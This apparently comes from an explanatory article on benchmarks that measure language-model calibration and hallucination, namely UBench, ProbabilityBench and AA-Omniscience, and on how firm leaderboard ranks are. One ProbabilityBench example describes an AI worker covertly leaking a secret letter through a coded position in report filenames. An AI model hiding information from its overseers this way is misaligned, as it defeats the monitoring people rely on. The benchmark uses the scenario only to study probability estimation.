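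Two GPT-4 runs also show how much the scores can vary by chance. To save money, the team ran GPT-4 on a random third of the questions for the main ranking and a random fifth for the temperature test. Both runs used the same prompt and the same near-zero temperature, but the average error was 30.1 in one and 26.8 in the other. ECE barely changed (17.7 against 17.3), while MCE changed by 5.5 points. The models in fifth to ninth place are 1.4 points apart, and the top three closed models lead the top three open ones by 1.0. Both gaps are smaller than the difference between the GPT-4 runs, so neither means much.

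All four measures test only calibration. If about half of the proposed answers are right, a model that always chose the 50–60 percent band would have an error of about 5 on every measure, far better than GPT-4o. A high rank on UBench therefore doesn't show that a model can spot wrong answers.

### Questions with known probabilities

All benchmarks that use real questions share another limit. A company either defaults or it doesn't, so a single outcome can't show whether the right forecast was 10 or 30 percent. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by using invented worlds in which every probability is known exactly. A model reads a short memo and estimates the chance that a paper will be accepted, that a company will default, or that an AI worker has leaked a secret.

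In the leak world, an AI worker files reports whose names contain a random 16-letter code. Half the time it leaks a secret letter by writing it into the code, at a position that depends on the type of report. For an error report, the position is the 13th. One memo describes an error report whose code has "h" in 13th place, and mentions that the secret letter is in the range from a to h. If the worker leaked, the secret letter must be h, which is in that range. If it didn't, the chance of the letter falling in the range was 8 in 26. Leaking and not leaking were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a leak is 1 / (1 + 8/26), or 0.765. The memo doesn't explain the rule about positions, so the model has to learn it from examples.

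Dai and colleagues compare the true probability $p$ with the reported one $q$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero only when the two agree. For $p = 0.765$, it is 0.08 for a report of 0.90 and 0.15 for a report of 0.50.

The benchmark covered 16 models, with 25 solved examples in the prompt and 900 new cases per world. Eight were ordinary language models and eight were decision models, which return a probability directly instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on leaks and defaults. Decision models made up 10 of the 14 entries that no other model beat on both price and quality. Gemini 3.8 Flash has no score on leaks because a content filter blocked 16 of its replies.

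The number of examples in the prompt can reverse the order of two models. On paper acceptance without examples, the small language model GPT-5.6 Luna had a KL of 0.199 and the decision model Jev had 0.248. With 50 examples, Jev improved to 0.203 and Luna worsened to 0.411. The published figures for this task imply that always forecasting the base rate, a 24.1 percent chance of acceptance, would score about 0.36, which is better than Luna's score with 50 examples.

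KL doesn't separate knowledge from calibration either. In the leak world, half of the workers leak, so a model that reports 50 percent for every memo is perfectly calibrated. Its KL is still about 0.47 at the middle difficulty level, because it hasn't found the rule.

The known probabilities also let the team test the calibration measures. They gave the true probabilities to a standard estimate of calibration error within subgroups, which should have returned zero. It returned a positive error at every sample size they tried, because the outcomes vary by chance. Some of the error that a benchmark such as UBench reports is therefore noise, and the share is larger when each band contains few answers.

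ProbabilityBench is a clean test of a narrow skill. Its memos follow fixed templates, and each case has two possible outcomes. The 16 models tested include none of those that lead the knowledge leaderboards.

### Leaderboards that reward abstaining

On most tests a guess can only help, so models learn to guess. In AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions on business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without web access, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of each,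 the net score is

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

A second measure, the hallucination rate, is $i / (p + i + a)$, the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully correct.

If a model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q - (1 - q)$ points on average, which is positive only when $q$ is above one half. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can distinguish answers that are more likely right than wrong from those that aren't. With a penalty of $\lambda$ points instead of one, the break-even probability is $\lambda / (1 + \lambda)$. The prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so the result also depends on how confident a model must be before it treats an answer as something it "knows".

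Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the standings since an October 2026 update. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the update cut the test to 3,000 questions, partly by removing those that had become too easy, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

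The table below breaks down the replies of five models. The missing shares are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores. The last column shows the score with half a point deducted for each wrong answer, an alternative that Jackson and colleagues discuss.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score | With half penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
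| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 57 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy in the 2025 test, yet it ranked below Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered less than half as many questions correctly but usually declined to answer the rest. This result supports the warning by Ye and colleagues that accuracy and reliability can diverge, and it does so better than anything in UBench. If the penalty for false statements is halved, however, GPT-5 moves well ahead of Haiku, and the two leading models of 2026 score about the same. The full penalty suits a user for whom a false statement does as much harm as a true one does good, but a lawyer or a quiz player might choose a different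 penalty.

Knowledge still strongly affects the net score. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro once led the leaderboard with 13 points, an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead by seven points in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy.

The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness, because a model that never answers gets a perfect 0 percent. Gemini 4 Argon's 4 percent partly reflects caution. Its net score is at most 46, so it answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly and left roughly half without a full answer. A model that declined every question would also have a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 in the 2025 test. The most cautious model in that test attempted 42 percent of the questions.

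Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its overall index of model ability, and has changed their weight several times. Accuracy and non-hallucination once counted equally, at 6.25 percent each. Artificial Analysis (2026) set them at 8 and 4 percent in June 2026, and they are now 10 and 5 percent. The company decides how much an honest "I don't know" is worth relative to a right answer, because this can't be determined from the benchmark questions.

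Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark on the same site, penalizes invented facts more heavily. A model drafts documents from case files, and Artificial Analysis gives a task no credit if the draft contains any serious hallucination. A model that gives up on a task also gets zero, so the benchmark penalizes false statements without rewarding abstention. HLE-Diamond, another widely used test, requires a confidence score with every exam answer, but Artificial Analysis reports only how many answers were right, even though calibration figures for the strongest models are scarce.

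### How firm a place in the ranking is

A new sample of similar questions would barely change the AA-Omniscience ranking. Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' scores on its public and private questions. A different mix of subjects would change the ranking more, because different models led in different subjects. In the 2025 test, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries, which may favour some models.

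Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how to calculate a range for a model's rank. They compare every pair of models with a statistical test, then count how many models are clearly better or worse than each one. If 3 of 15 models are clearly better than a given model and 9 are clearly worse, its true rank is between fourth and sixth.

They applied this to accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, using 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 answers per model as separate evidence, every model had a certain rank, but this establishes the order only on those exact questions. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the intervals widened until three models could each have been fourth. Varying the prompt made much less difference, even with the number of prompts cut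 to 57. On virology alone, almost no model was clearly better than another.

The weak effect of the prompts probably doesn't apply to uncertainty rankings. Neuhof and Benjamini averaged over 100 wordings of the same multiple-choice task, while the prompts in UBench differed in whether they included an instruction to reason. A model can also change its stated confidence without changing its answer.

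Based on the shares in the table, the choice of AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions alone gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's 6-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is probably real under the current penalty, but the 2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is too small to tell which ranks second.
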